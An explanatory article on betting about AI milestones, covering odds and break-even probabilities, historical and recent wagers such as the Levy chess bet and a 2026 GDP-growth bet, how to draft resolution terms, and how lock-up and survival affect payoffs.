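# Betting on AI milestones: terms, odds, payment and the problem of surviving to collect

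## What a bet on an AI milestone is and why its payoff can depend on survival

A bet on an AI milestone is an agreement between people who disagree about what artificial intelligence will do, or how it will affect the world, by a certain date. The milestone is a stated capability or effect that either has or has not occurred by then, such as a program beating a particular chess master, a national economy growing by 15% within a year, or humanity dying out. Each side puts up a stake, the sum it will lose if it is wrong. Written conditions, called resolution criteria, determine who has won, and settlement is when a winner emerges and payment falls due. People have made such bets since at least 1968, mostly in private, for ten pounds to a few hundred thousand dollars, and often over three to twenty years.

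Most of these bets work like a bet on an election. But in some, the predicted event may determine whether the winner is alive to collect or has any use for the money.

### Stakes, odds and break-even probability

Suppose Ruth believes that by the end of 2030 a household robot on general sale will be able to clean a kitchen it has never seen before, and Paul doubts it. They agree on odds of 4 to 1 against the robot: Ruth stakes $100, Paul stakes $400, and the winner keeps both sums. If p is the probability of the milestone, Ruth's expected gain in dollars is

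400p − 100(1 − p) = 500p − 100,

which is zero when p is 0.2. That 20% is the break-even probability. Ruth should want the bet if she puts the robot's chances above it, and Paul should want it if he puts them below. More generally, odds of k to 1 have a break-even probability of 1/(k + 1), so even money corresponds to 50% and 9 to 1 to 10%.

Suppose Ruth's estimate is 35% and Paul's is 10%. Ruth then expects to gain $75 and Paul expects to gain $50. Whatever one wins the other loses, so both can expect to gain only because they calculate from different probabilities. Their expected gains add up to $125, which is the $500 pot multiplied by the 25-point gap between their estimates, and would add up to zero if they agreed. People who disagree can find acceptable odds as long as the break-even probability lies between their estimates, which for Ruth and Paul means odds from a little under 2 to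 1 up to 9 to 1. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), the published terms of a wager between two economic skeptics and three believers in rapid growth, sets the same odds as this example, with $240,000 against $60,000.

### The Levy bet

The early model for bets on AI milestones is a bet about chess. In August 1968 David Levy, then the Scottish champion, attended a workshop on machine intelligence in Edinburgh. At a party one evening he played a game against John McCarthy, a Stanford professor and one of the founders of AI research. McCarthy lost, and said that a computer program would beat Levy within ten years. By Levy's account in *The Levy Bet* (Levy and Newborn, 1982), he responded by offering to bet £500 that none would. Donald Michie, who hosted the party and headed Edinburgh's machine intelligence department, took half of the bet, and McCarthy took the other half.

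Levy was earning £895 a year. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of David Levy* (2006), recorded 37 years after the event, he recalls choosing the figure arbitrarily and not expecting McCarthy to accept. They shook hands on a deadline of the end of August 1978 and wrote nothing down. Levy mentions no odds, so this was presumably an even-money bet, with a break-even probability of 50%. Others joined on the same terms. Seymour Papert, another AI researcher, wanted to bet that five years would be enough, but Levy thought that would be unfair to Papert and bet him £250 over the original ten. Ed Kozdrowicki, who worked on a chess program called COKO, added £250, and around 1974 Michie doubled his share to £500. That brought the total to £1,250, more than Levy's yearly salary when he made the first bet.

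According to the Computer History Museum's *Levy's Bet*, Levy saw no point in a formal challenge match before 1977 because no program was good enough. He played the deciding match in Toronto in 1978, scheduled for six games, against Chess 4.7, a program by David Slate and Larry Atkin running on a mainframe in Minnesota. He nearly lost the first game but drew because the program failed to win an ending three pawns up. He won the next two by what he called doing nothing, but doing it very carefully. He made quiet moves whose purpose lay further ahead than the program could search, and waited for it to weaken its own position. Needing only half a point more, he tried to out-calculate the program in the fourth game and lost. He returned to his waiting strategy in the fifth and won the match 3½–1½, with the last game unplayed.

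The handshake agreement had not defined what it meant to "beat" Levy. The Chess Programming Wiki's *Levy versus Chess 1978* describes the bet as one about a tournament match, and Levy (1978), in a *Spectator* column that autumn, assumed that a tied match would have won him the bet. But a program had just beaten him in a game, and a less friendly opponent might have argued that this counted. McCarthy sent a check and a letter saying that he did not mind losing, because he had expected an intelligent program to beat Levy and the strong programs of 1978 relied on "brute force", examining enormous numbers of positions. Michie and Papert were also gracious, but Kozdrowicki never paid.

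Levy won a second bet, for $1,000 over five years, and then offered prize money to the first team whose program could beat him in a match. Deep Thought did so in 1989, by four games to nil. McCarthy was right that a program would eventually beat Levy, but it took about twice as long as he had predicted, and he lost because the bet had a deadline. Levy's forecast was also less secure than his winnings suggest. He admitted in the *Spectator* that the match had been far harder than he had thought possible in 1968.

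### Why people make these bets

The plainest motive for betting is profit. Levy says that he normally bets only when he thinks he is going to win. The economist Bryan Caplan, who has made a long series of public bets, wrote in *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (2026) that he expected to double his money in under four years on a wager about human extinction. He also bets because, as he wrote at Econlib (2013), betting is a very good way of discovering what people really think and who is right.

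A bet has to replace loose language with terms a judge can check. For example, Caplan has a wager with Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. Karnofsky suspects that AI will change the world economy dramatically, for better or worse, while Caplan does not expect anything dramatic soon. In *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Caplan dismisses that description as "vague poetry" and then sets out the literal terms. Karnofsky wins $5,000 if, in any year up to the end of 2044, real world output is at least four times its 2024 level or at most half of it. Otherwise Caplan wins $1,000. At these stakes, the bet breaks even if Karnofsky has a one in six chance of winning, or about 17%.

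The economist Alex Tabarrok calls a bet a tax on bullshit. In Marginal Revolution's *Bets and Beliefs*, he explains that a tax reduces the supply of the thing taxed, so the prospect of having to bet makes people think harder before they speak, even if they never lose money. This effect is hard to test because nobody can count the claims people decided not to make.

The last purpose of a bet is to show conviction. McCarthy could learn more about Levy's confidence from a stake of half a year's salary than from an argument over drinks. *Long Bets as Charitable Giving Opportunity*, a critical review of a public registry for long-term wagers, grants that a bet can make a forecaster accountable and build a track record, but says that almost everyone who bets gets minimal publicity. The registry's one famous bet drew attention because Warren Buffett made it, for a very large sum. Someone who wants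 to draw attention to a danger may also accept odds that a profit-seeker would turn down, and the terms alone do not show which motive the bettor had.

### Who is left to collect

Ruth's calculation assumed that $400 in winnings is worth $400 to the winner. The collection factor is the value of the winnings in a given outcome as a share of their face value, after allowing for death, non-payment and money losing its usefulness. If the $400 would be worth only $200 to Ruth, her collection factor is 0.5. Bets on AI fall into three groups according to how the milestone affects this factor.

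Many AI milestones have almost no effect on whether the winner of a bet can collect and spend the money. A benchmark score, a chess match or a passed examination leaves both parties' lives and finances as they were. In 2016 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for his warnings about AI, bet several thousand dollars that the Go program AlphaGo would not beat the champion Lee Sedol. He lost, as he mentions in a comment beneath Caplan (2017), and the winners could spend the money as they pleased. A $20,000 wager on whether a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029 is another example. These are fixed-date bets, in which payment comes after the outcome is known and either side can expect to collect if it wins.

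Explosive economic growth is a harder case because it can change how much money is worth to the winner. The parties to the 2026 growth bet indexed their stakes to consumer prices, which protects the winner against inflation, but no price index can correct for a change in how much good an extra dollar does. A winner whose savings have multiplied may hardly notice the payment, while one who has lost a livelihood to automation may need it badly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* quotes economists who thought rapid progress might lead many people to leave the workforce, some of whom also raised the possibility of social collapse or war. A bettor might therefore value the winnings more or less than the same sum today, depending on the kind of upheaval they expect.

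If one side of a bet wins only in the event of extinction, that side's collection factor is zero. Suppose Ruth bets $100 at 4 to 1 that AI will kill everyone by 2030. The 400p term drops out of her expected gain and leaves −100(1 − p), which is a loss unless extinction is certain. Better odds do not help her. Paul could offer 4,000 to 1 without risk because no one could ever make him pay, so his offer would not be evidence that he thinks extinction is unlikely. This is a survival-dependent bet, meaning that one outcome makes it unlikely that the winner will be alive, get paid or be able to use the money. In 2017, Caplan and Yudkowsky avoided this problem by having Caplan, the optimist, pay at the start.

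Some bets don't fit neatly into one group. Karnofsky can win his bet through a fourfold boom or through a catastrophe that halves world output, and a dollar would be worth very different amounts to him in the two cases. The grouping also depends on the bettor's other beliefs. The arrival of the first AI system that can do AI research by itself sounds like a mere test result, but someone who expects that system to destroy humanity within months has little reason to make an ordinary bet on it.

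### Four ways to win and not benefit

"The winner may not collect" covers four different failures:

1. The bettor dies. This needs no catastrophe, only a long enough horizon. In the AI Newsletter (2006) a member of St Peter's College describes a bet of June 1986 with a fellow member that AI would hold human-equivalent conversation within 50 years. The two are to meet in the college bar, where the loser hands over £10 at its 1986 value, provided that both of them are still there in 2036. Caplan and Karnofsky agreed that the death of either cancels the money but that a judge will still name a winner.

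2. The loser defaults, through inability or unwillingness to pay. Kozdrowicki's £250 was a fifth of what Levy had won, so the collection factor was only 0.8 in a bet among colleagues, with a famous result that no one disputed.

3. The courts, the currency or the means of exchange cease to work. A loser may then be solvent and honest and still have no way of paying, and a winner facing a dishonest one has nowhere to enforce the debt. A milder case is the loss of the price index on which the amount depends, and Caplan and Yudkowsky included a clause for that.

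4. Money loses its use. The payment arrives in full, but everything the winner wants is already free, or nothing the winner wants is for sale, or there is too little time left in which to spend it.

Death or default can keep either side from collecting its winnings, as in bets on sports or elections. But a breakdown of trade, or a world in which money has no use, would result from the upheaval that one side predicted, so it would reduce only that side's winnings. Odds of 4 to 1 are therefore worse for Ruth, who predicted the upheaval, than they look on paper.

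## Choosing the milestone and writing the terms

Ruth and Paul agreed on odds before they had settled most of the other terms. Their milestone, a robot "on general sale" that can clean an unfamiliar kitchen, leaves much to dispute. The robot might be on sale in only one city, or wash the dishes and ignore the floor. Somebody also has to choose the kitchen and decide whether it is clean. Such questions are best answered before signing, when neither side knows which answer will favor it.

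The parties first find a quantity whose future value they forecast differently. They then name the source that will report it, set a threshold and a deadline, and choose a judge. After that, they agree on what happens if the result is too close to call, the figure changes after publication, or the source disappears.

### Finding something to disagree about

People with very different pictures of the future may still expect the same thing of a particular measure. Suppose Ruth and Paul each write down, without conferring, a probability for three events by the end of 2030. With their $500 pot, the gaps between their estimates give these combined expected gains:

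| Milestone | Ruth | Paul | Gap | Combined expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An AI system passes a given law exam | 97% | 94% | 3 points | $15 |
| The kitchen robot goes on sale | 35% | 10% | 25 points | $125 |
| US output per person grows 15% in a year | 8% | 1% | 7 points | $35 |

The exam is easy to judge but hardly worth betting on. The robot offers the largest gain, but someone will have to design a test for it. Growth may be closest to what they disagree about, and a government agency already measures it.

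### The 2026 growth bet, clause by clause

On 14 August 2026 the economist Benjamin Moll proposed a growth bet on the social network X. The philosopher William MacAskill replied with draft terms the same day, and by 16 August they had a deal that included three other people. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* records it as three separate wagers at 4 to 1. MacAskill stakes $10,000 against Moll's $40,000, while Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen each stake $25,000 against $100,000 from Andrew Ho. In Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), Tabarrok sides with Moll but thinks both sides are sincere.

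**The quantity and its source.** The bet uses real gross domestic product per capita, the inflation-adjusted value of US output divided by population. The terms name the publisher, the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), and give the code of the quarterly series. A bet on "economic growth" would have left open whether to adjust for inflation or divide by population, and whose figures to use.

**The threshold.** Fast growth wins if, in any quarter Q up to the last quarter of 2033,

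output per person in Q ≥ 1.15 × the highest output per person in any quarter up to Q − 4,

where Q − 4 is the same quarter a year earlier. An economy growing steadily would have to expand by about 3.6% every quarter for a year. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, reserves "explosive" for growth of more than 30% a year in world output, so the bet asks for half that rate, in one country and per person. The lower figure makes for a better test. With a threshold of 30%, Moll and Ho would win in a world where output per person grew by 25% a year, although almost everything they expected about the economy would have turned out wrong.

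**The previous peak.** Annual growth compares a quarter with the same quarter a year earlier, so it can be high after a slump. If output per person falls from 100 to 87 and reaches 101 a year later, annual growth is 16%, even though output per person is only 1% higher than before the slump. The peak rule measures growth from the previous peak instead, so output per person would have to reach 115. This never makes the condition easier to meet, because output per person in the year-earlier quarter can't exceed the peak.

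**Humans only.** Suppose output rises by 20% in a year when official statistics begin to count AI systems as people, adding a tenth to the population. Output per head then rises by only 9%, since 1.20/1.10 is about 1.09. The terms would still divide output by the human population. The document links the peak rule to a post by Moll and the humans-only rule to one by MacAskill, so each man addressed the loophole that could have cost him money.

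**Close calls and revisions.** The BEA estimates each quarter's output three times over about three months and goes on revising it in later years. Normally the bet settles on the first release that shows a qualifying quarter. If a release puts growth over the peak between 14.5% and 15.5%, the third estimate for that quarter decides. Once the bet has settled, later revisions do not reopen it. The following cases show how these rules combine:

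| First release | Later figure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 16.2% | Third estimate of 14.8% | Fast growth wins on the first release and keeps the win |
| 15.2% | Third estimate of 14.9% | The quarter does not count |
| 14.8% | Third estimate of 15.1% | Fast growth wins on the third estimate |
| 13.0% | Revised to 16.0% two years later, with the bet still open | Fast growth wins on the revision |

In the first case the side with the worse claim wins, which is a drawback of making the result prompt and final. The rules also slightly favour the side betting on fast growth, because an upward revision can win the bet at any time before it settles, while a downward revision cannot reverse a win.

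**Only one side can be paid early.** A single qualifying quarter would prove that fast growth happened, so MacAskill, Albanie and Cohen could be paid in 2030. Moll and Ho are betting that no such quarter will occur, and nobody can confirm that until the BEA publishes its first estimate for the end of 2033, in early 2034. Any bet that something will happen by a given date has this asymmetry.

**The judge.** If the result is disputed or ambiguous, for instance because the BEA has abandoned the series, a neutral arbiter decides. This is the weakest clause in the document because the parties have put off choosing the arbiter. By the time they need one, each side will know which candidates lean its way. They could have avoided this by naming a person and a substitute in August 2026. The terms also name no replacement for either the output series or the consumer price index that adjusts the stakes.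 A repair might read:

> If the BEA stops publishing the series, the parties will divide its real GDP figure by the Census Bureau's estimate of the human population. If either figure is missing, [name], or [name] if the first person cannot, will choose the closest official substitute.

The winning condition does not require AI to have caused the growth. Proving the cause of a boom would take economists years, so the parties rely on the threshold instead. They evidently think nothing other than AI is likely to produce 15% growth.

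### Designing a test 27 years ahead

No agency publishes a figure for machine intelligence, so anyone betting on it also has to design the measurement. The most thorough attempt is the wager between the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor on whether a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029. The $20,000 goes to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil wins, according to the bet's entry in the Long Bets registry, *Bet 1* (2002).

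Alan Turing proposed in 1950 that a judge should converse by text with a machine and a person and try to tell them apart. He did not specify how long the conversation should last or how expert the judge should be. In *A wager on the Turing test*, Kurzweil (2002) gives the rules he and Kapor wrote to fill those gaps. A committee of three appoints three judges and three human "foils", whom the judges must not know personally or by reputation. Each judge chats for two hours with each foil and with the computer, for a total of 24 hours of interviews per trial.

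The computer then has to pass two tests. At least two judges must believe it is human. The judges also rank the four candidates from least to most human, and the computer's median rank must equal or beat that of at least two foils. Generous judges might call all four candidates human, which would let a poor program pass the first test, so the ranking makes them choose between the candidates.

Much of the document guards against changes that might come over 27 years. A "human" must be biological and unenhanced by the standards of 2001, so a judge with a neural implant is not eligible. A "computer" may not contain biological neurons. Kurzweil and Kapor each hold a seat on the committee or name someone to fill it. If either is unavailable, the Long Now Foundation, which administers the wager, must appoint someone who represents the views in that man's original essay. The two men can amend the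 rules by agreement, but only if a rule is inconsistent, unfair, impossible to carry out or contrary to Turing's intent. If either is unavailable, the committee takes over this power.

These rules helped in 2014, when contest organizers announced that the chatbot Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test. Kurzweil could have claimed victory, but in a response reposted by Integral Options (2014), he called the program about typical for chatbots of the time and pointed readers to the rules he had agreed on with Kapor. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) reports that Kurzweil expected a long period of dubious claims.

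The rules set a minimum of three trials per session, but not how many of them the computer must pass. Suppose it has a 30% chance of passing each trial, independently of the others. Its chance of passing at least one of three is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%, while its chance of passing all three is 0.3³, or under 3%. The committee can write detailed procedures, and one that sets the required number of passes could decide the bet.

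A second difficulty comes from how AI developed. In 2002 it was natural to assume that a machine intelligent enough to pass as human would try to. The rules allow the computer to invent a life story, but a system that admits to being an AI will fail. Commenters on *AGI When?*, a question on the play-money prediction market Manifold, argue that no developer will train a model to lie as thoroughly as the test requires, so Kurzweil should lose under the rules as written. Most forecasters seem unconvinced. Barnett's (2020) question on the forecasting site Metaculus, *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, stood at 85% in October 2025. But if the commenters are right, Kapor could win even if machines become more capable than Kurzweil needed them to be. Kurzweil might then appeal to Turing's intent and ask for an amendment, but he would need Kapor's consent as long as both men are available.

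### Leaving it to a panel

Gary Marcus, a scientist and critic of generative AI, and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, wrote a much shorter agreement in December 2024. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, list ten tasks. Brundage wins if AI systems can perform at least eight of them by the end of 2027, in the opinion of a panel that both men accept. The tasks are:

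1. follow a new film, including its plot twists and jokes, and answer questions about it;
2. do the same for new novels;
3. write engaging short biographies and obituaries without invented facts;
4. learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it;
5. write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases;
6. write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description or with a non-expert user;
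7. write books of Pulitzer quality, both fiction and non-fiction;
8. write screenplays of Oscar quality;
9. make scientific discoveries of Nobel quality;
10. turn proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check.

Tasks 7 to 9 must involve little or no human help. Some of the list goes back to 2022, when Marcus offered Elon Musk a bet on five tasks. Other experts backed the offer, raising the pot to $500,000, but Musk never answered (Marcus and Wadhwa, 2022). The bet with Brundage leaves out physical tasks, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, so that the result does not depend on advances in robotics.

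If Brundage loses, he gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice, and if Marcus loses, he gives $2,000 to one of Brundage's. In an ordinary cash bet with these stakes, Brundage would need about a 91% chance of winning (20,000/22,000) to break even. But both men have promised to donate their full amounts whatever happens, so the result only determines who chooses where the $22,000 goes.

Eight out of ten is harder to reach than it sounds, because three of the tasks call for work of prize-winning quality. A system that did everything else on the list would score seven, so Brundage cannot win without a Pulitzer-quality pair of books, an Oscar-quality screenplay or a Nobel-quality discovery. Experts take years to agree on which discoveries deserve a Nobel Prize, and the panel has only "perhaps months". In January 2025, forecasters on the Metaculus question *Who will win the bet between Gary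 Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning. On related questions, they gave a 99% chance to AI reading a novel and reliably answering questions about it before 2030, and 90% to the task with proofs.

Other clauses favor Brundage. A task counts if it is technically feasible with modest resources, which the terms put at about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work. It counts even if nobody has done it, so he does not lose a point because no company saw a market for automated obituaries, for example. The drawback is that the panel may have to judge what a system could have done.

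Only the proof task has a numerical standard, which the parties added after the mathematician Daniel Litt objected to the original wording. The system must succeed on 20 out of 20 papers from different areas of mathematics. This standard is severe, because a system that handles 95% of such papers would get through all 20 only about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36). The same amendment limits how many extra pages of background the system may need to read for a proof, but the limit is written as "N [TBA]".

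Marcus's own count shows how differently the other tasks can be read. In *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, published on 2 September, Marcus (2026) puts the number of tasks AI has solved at "approximately zero". He does not go through them one by one, and as a party to the bet he has no authority to decide it. Words such as "reliably" and "almost any" leave him room to count a single bad failure against a system, while Brundage might point to a high success rate. A panel with broad discretion can settle this disagreement, but nobody can predict its ruling from the terms. The parties could have reduced the uncertainty by setting a sample size and a pass rate for each of the simpler tasks and leaving only the three that need taste to the panel's judgment.

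### Seventeen conditions at once

Some skeptics would rather bet on economic statistics than on judgments of AI systems. In February 2026 the writer Freddie deBoer offered a bet to Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten. His post, *I'm Offering Scott Alexander a Wager About AI's Effects*, complains that people make extreme predictions about AI without evidence. According to the passage quoted at Astral Codex Ten, he would stake $5,000 on the claim that AI "will not meaningfully disrupt the economy" in three years, with payment on 14 February 2029. In a passage quoted in Kling's *AI and the Economy*, deBoer explains that he chose economic statistics because terms like AGI (artificial general intelligence) let people keep changing the standard.

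Manifold's *Would Freddie deBoer win his proposed bet with Scott Alexander?* reproduces all 17 conditions, and deBoer wins only if every one holds. Unemployment must be no higher than 18%. Real output must be no more than 30% below or 35% above its February 2026 level. The S&P 500 share index may fall by up to 60% or rise by up to 225%. Labor productivity may not grow by more than 8% in any year or 20% over the three years. No occupational category in the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) figures may lose half its jobs. The other conditions cover inflation, profits, white-collar work and inequality.

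Many readers thought the limits absurdly wide. DeBoer replied beneath Kling's post that unemployment had reached 15% only about five years earlier for reasons unrelated to AI, and that he had found it hard to set limits that some other catastrophe would not break. Moll and MacAskill had the same problem, since a bet that ignores causes needs a threshold that other causes won't push the figures past. But wide limits can let someone win even though their view of the world was wrong. Output could grow by 10% a year for three years, a total of 33%, without breaking deBoer's output condition. The productivity limit would probably still give Alexander the win in that case, though productivity could be up only 20% if total hours worked rose by about 11%.

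Requiring 17 things at once also makes the odds hard to judge. If the conditions were independent and each had a 90% chance of holding, all 17 would hold only 17% of the time. At 97% each, they would all hold 60% of the time. One commenter on Manifold's market on the separate conditions put most of them at around 90%, yet the market on the whole set stood at 60% in February. The prices may come from different days, but traders seem to have assumed that the conditions would tend to hold or fail together, since a single upheaval could break several of them.

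The occupation clause is the likeliest to fail by accident. The BLS sorts jobs into broad groups and hundreds of narrow occupations, and "category" could mean either. Kling, an economist, warns that deBoer could lose because some tiny occupation shrank from 200,000 jobs to 100,000. A commenter on Manifold suggests interpreters and translators, whose work current AI already threatens. DeBoer could have protected himself with one more line:

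> "Category" means a major group in the BLS occupational classification in use on 14 February 2026. If the BLS changes its classification, the parties will compare employment using its published conversion tables.

The dates also need revising, because the conditions must all be true on 14 February 2029, the day of payment, and official statistics appear weeks or months after the period they describe. Some inequality figures take more than a year, and the terms do not name a source for them. The growth bet avoids the timing problem because it is settled only after the BEA publishes its figures.

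TBPN Digest's *Writer Fredrik deBoer bets against AI economic apocalypse* (2026), which summarizes an interview with deBoer on 18 February, says that Alexander countered with ten years instead of three and that the bet remained unsettled. DeBoer saw this as a retreat from a bold claim to a safer one. This is deBoer's account, and a longer horizon can be consistent with a bold view. One commenter at Astral Codex Ten discusses a forecast that gives AGI a 25% chance by 2027 but allows up to ten years after that for AI to take over half of knowledge work. Someone who believed this could expect most of deBoer's conditions to hold until 2029. Kling rejects deBoer's skepticism and thinks many or all of the limits will be broken within six or eight years, yet he gives deBoer about a 60% chance of winning. The three-year bet therefore misses much of the disagreement. A pair of bets on the same conditions,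 one ending in 2029 and one in 2036, would show where the two sides disagree.

### When the benchmark changes

A benchmark is a standard set of problems for comparing AI systems. Benchmarks are convenient for bets because somebody else has written the test and publishes the scores. For example, *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, by Barnett and Besiroglu, includes among its milestones a score above 80% on every task in MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exams. Three events in 2026 show how a bet on a score can go wrong.

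**Two scores on the same day.** ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar game-like environments, all of which humans can solve. A model plays them through a harness, the software that shows it the game, manages what it can remember and passes on its moves. ARC Prize Foundation (September 2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, reported that OpenAI's model scored 62.7% on the Standard harness, which is the same for every developer. On the Provider Adapter harness, which uses memory-management features designed by OpenAI, it scored 99.9%. Suppose Ruth had bet Paul in the spring that some system would score 80% by the end of the year. Both could now produce an official figure from the same organization, and adding "as verified by ARC Prize" to the terms would not have helped. They needed a rule for multiple scores:

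> If ARC Prize publishes more than one score for the same system, the score that counts is the one it uses to compare systems from different developers. If ARC Prize does not identify that score, the lowest score counts.

ARC Prize treats the Standard harness as the like-for-like measure, so under this clause Astra's scores would not have won Ruth the bet. If she wanted to bet on what a developer can achieve with any software, she should have asked for the highest score to count, and Paul should have asked for better odds in return.

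**A corrected test.** FrontierMath is a collection of very hard mathematics problems, and Tier 4 is its hardest level. In June 2026 its publisher, the research group Epoch AI, released a corrected version. Epoch AI (June 2026), in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, reported that the update dealt with errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Tier 4 went from 50 problems to 43. A bet on solving 25 problems would have become harder, because 25 is half of the old set and 58% of the new one. Errors in an answer key can also make a bet impossible to win. If six of 50 official answers were wrong, a system that solved every problem correctly would score 88% and miss a threshold of 90%. The parties could have written:

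> The threshold is a percentage of all problems in the version of the test that is current when Epoch AI publishes the score. A corrected version replaces the earlier one when it is released, but does not reopen a settled bet. If fewer than half of the original problems remain, the judge decides whether the new version is still the same test.

Like the growth bet, this puts a final result ahead of a perfectly accurate one.

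SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can fix real software bugs. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of the benchmark and said it was no longer a useful measure of coding ability. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, models had seen some of the problems in training, which can raise their scores. At least 59.4% of the 138 problems OpenAI audited had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions, which can lower scores. That is about 82 of the 500 problems in the full set, so even a flawless programmer might have trouble scoring much above 84%.

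A bettor holding a wager on 95% would want to know whether it was still on, and from what date. OpenAI had a stake in the answer because its own models compete on the benchmark. Epoch AI (September 2026), in *SWE-bench Verified*, did not rate it "Flawed" until 3 September, more than six months later. The contract has to say whose verdict counts:

> If Epoch AI rates the benchmark flawed, or its maintainers withdraw it because of errors or leaked problems, later scores do not count. The bet then moves to [second benchmark] at [threshold]. If that benchmark is also unavailable, the bet is void and each side keeps its stake. If the maintainers withdraw the benchmark because systems solve nearly every problem, the judge will settle the bet on the last published scores.

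The last sentence protects the side that expects progress. Benchmarks often fall out of use because models have become too good at them. Without that sentence, Ruth could lose because models improved so quickly that the benchmark was dropped before the bet was settled.

Borrowing a question from a forecasting site carries the same risk. In *A bet for Samo Burja*, Helm-Burger offered $1,000 against $100 that AGI would arrive within five years and proposed a Metaculus question to settle the bet. A commenter objected that the post did not lay out the criteria. Copying the question's full text into the terms, with the date, would have answered the objection and protected both sides if the site later changed the wording.

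### A checklist for the draft

1. Write each side's probability next to the milestone. If the two are close, try another milestone or a later date.
2. Name the publisher, the exact series or benchmark, and the version. For a benchmark, name the harness too.
3. State the threshold, what it is measured against, and whether hitting it exactly counts.
4. Give one deadline for the event and another for publication of the evidence.
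5. Name a judge and a substitute before anyone signs.
6. Define a close call, choose the estimate that decides it, and say whether a settled bet can reopen.
7. Name a replacement source, and say what happens to the stakes if that fails too.
8. Say whether either side can win before the deadline.
9. Ask each side to describe a future in which it was right about AI but lost the bet. If that future is at all likely, change the terms.

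## Setting the odds when the winner may not collect

At 4 to 1, Ruth breaks even if the robot has a 20% chance of arriving in time. This calculation holds if she pays nothing before settlement and $400 in winnings will be worth $400 to her. If either condition fails, her break-even probability changes.

### When no money moves until settlement

Suppose Ruth and Paul shake hands, keep their money, and agree that the loser will pay on a fixed date four years away. Ruth can earn 4% a year on her savings, so a dollar on that date is worth about 85 cents to her today, since 1/1.04⁴ ≈ 0.855. Her expected gain in today's money is

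0.855 × [400p − 100(1 − p)].

The discount applies equally to her possible winnings and losses, so her expected gain is still zero when p is 0.2. At her own estimate of 35%, she expects to gain about $64 in today's money instead of $75. A higher interest rate or a later date would shrink that gain but could never make it negative.

This cancellation has two conditions. The first is that a dollar buys the same amount whichever side wins. Inflation that is the same in both cases doesn't change the break-even probability, because it shrinks the value of the $400 and the $100 in proportion. But suppose prices would rise by 50% with the robot and by 10% without it. Ruth would then stand to win $267 at today's prices and to lose $91, so her break-even probability would be about 25%. Indexing the stakes to consumer prices removes this problem.

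The other condition is that both outcomes share one settlement date. If Ruth could collect after two years but would not have to pay until after four, she could earn two years' interest on her winnings, and her break-even would fall to about 19%. The believers in the 2026 growth bet have the same advantage because they can collect early.

### What a deposit costs

Now suppose Ruth and Paul each hand over their stake at the start, and the money sits in an account that earns no interest. The return they give up is the lock-up cost. Even someone certain of winning $1 in four years should pay no more than about 85 cents for it, because 85 cents in savings at 4% would grow to about $1 in that time.

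*When Certainty Is Not Worth It* (Gebele and Matthes, 2026) gives an example from Polymarket, a prediction market where traders buy shares that pay $1 if a prediction comes true. For months, a share that would pay out unless Jesus Christ returned in 2025 cost about 96 cents. A buyer stood to earn roughly 4.2% but had to leave the money there for most of the year, so even someone certain of the outcome might reasonably have decided not to buy.

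The deposit costs Paul more than Ruth because he locks up four times as much money. The $500 pot is worth $427 today to someone sure of winning it. Ruth puts in $100, so she breaks even if the robot has a 23.4% chance of arriving (100/427). Paul puts in $400, so he needs to be 93.6% sure that it won't arrive, and he is only 90% sure. He expected to gain $50 on a handshake, but with a deposit he expects to lose about $15.

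Page and Clemen (2013), in *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?*, derive the general rule. A share costs q and pays $1 if the event happens, and G is the factor by which money would grow elsewhere before settlement. The buyer's q would have grown to qG by then, so they should buy only if the event's probability is above qG. Someone betting against the event pays 1 − q for the opposite share, and should do so only if the probability is below 1 − (1 − q)G. Anyone whose estimate lies between the two limits should not bet. For Ruth and Paul, q is 0.2 and G is 1.17, so the limits are 23.4% and 6.4%.

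The gap between these limits is G − 1, or 17 points here, whatever the price. Ruth and Paul are 25 points apart, so they can still agree on a bet if they change the odds. But only odds between about 2.3 and 3.3 to 1 suit them both, whereas on a handshake they could have chosen anything from just under 2 to 1 up to 9 to 1. If the deposits were locked up for 5.7 years at 4%, the lock-up cost would reach 25% and no odds would suit them both. After about 18 years, savings would have doubled, and even a person certain that the robot was coming and a person certain that it was not would have no deposit bet that both wanted.

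The remedy is to put the deposits in something that earns a return and let the winner take the return as well. If the pot grows as fast as the bettors' other savings, the lock-up cost disappears and Ruth is back to 20%. Polymarket now pays 4% on some long-dated positions, and Kalshi, its main rival, also pays interest.

Maresca (2026), in *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?*, tested how much this matters by having language models trade in simulated markets. They put about 75% of their wealth into bets when settlement was four days away, but only 17% when it was two years away. Paying interest raised the two-year figure to 62%. Simulated traders may not behave like people, and Maresca points out that many people would compare a bet with the stock market, where they might expect to earn more than 4%. The platforms pay interest on a position's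 current market value, so a trader who puts in $500 and sees the price halve earns interest on only $250. A private bettor would do better to ask for interest on the full deposit.

### The collection factor

Lock-up costs arise whoever wins. Death, default and the failure of money can be much more likely in one outcome than in the other, and they require a separate adjustment. Suppose a bettor risks 1 to win b, with no money moving until settlement, and has a collection factor of a. The expected gain is

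abp − (1 − p),

which is zero when

p = 1/(1 + ab).

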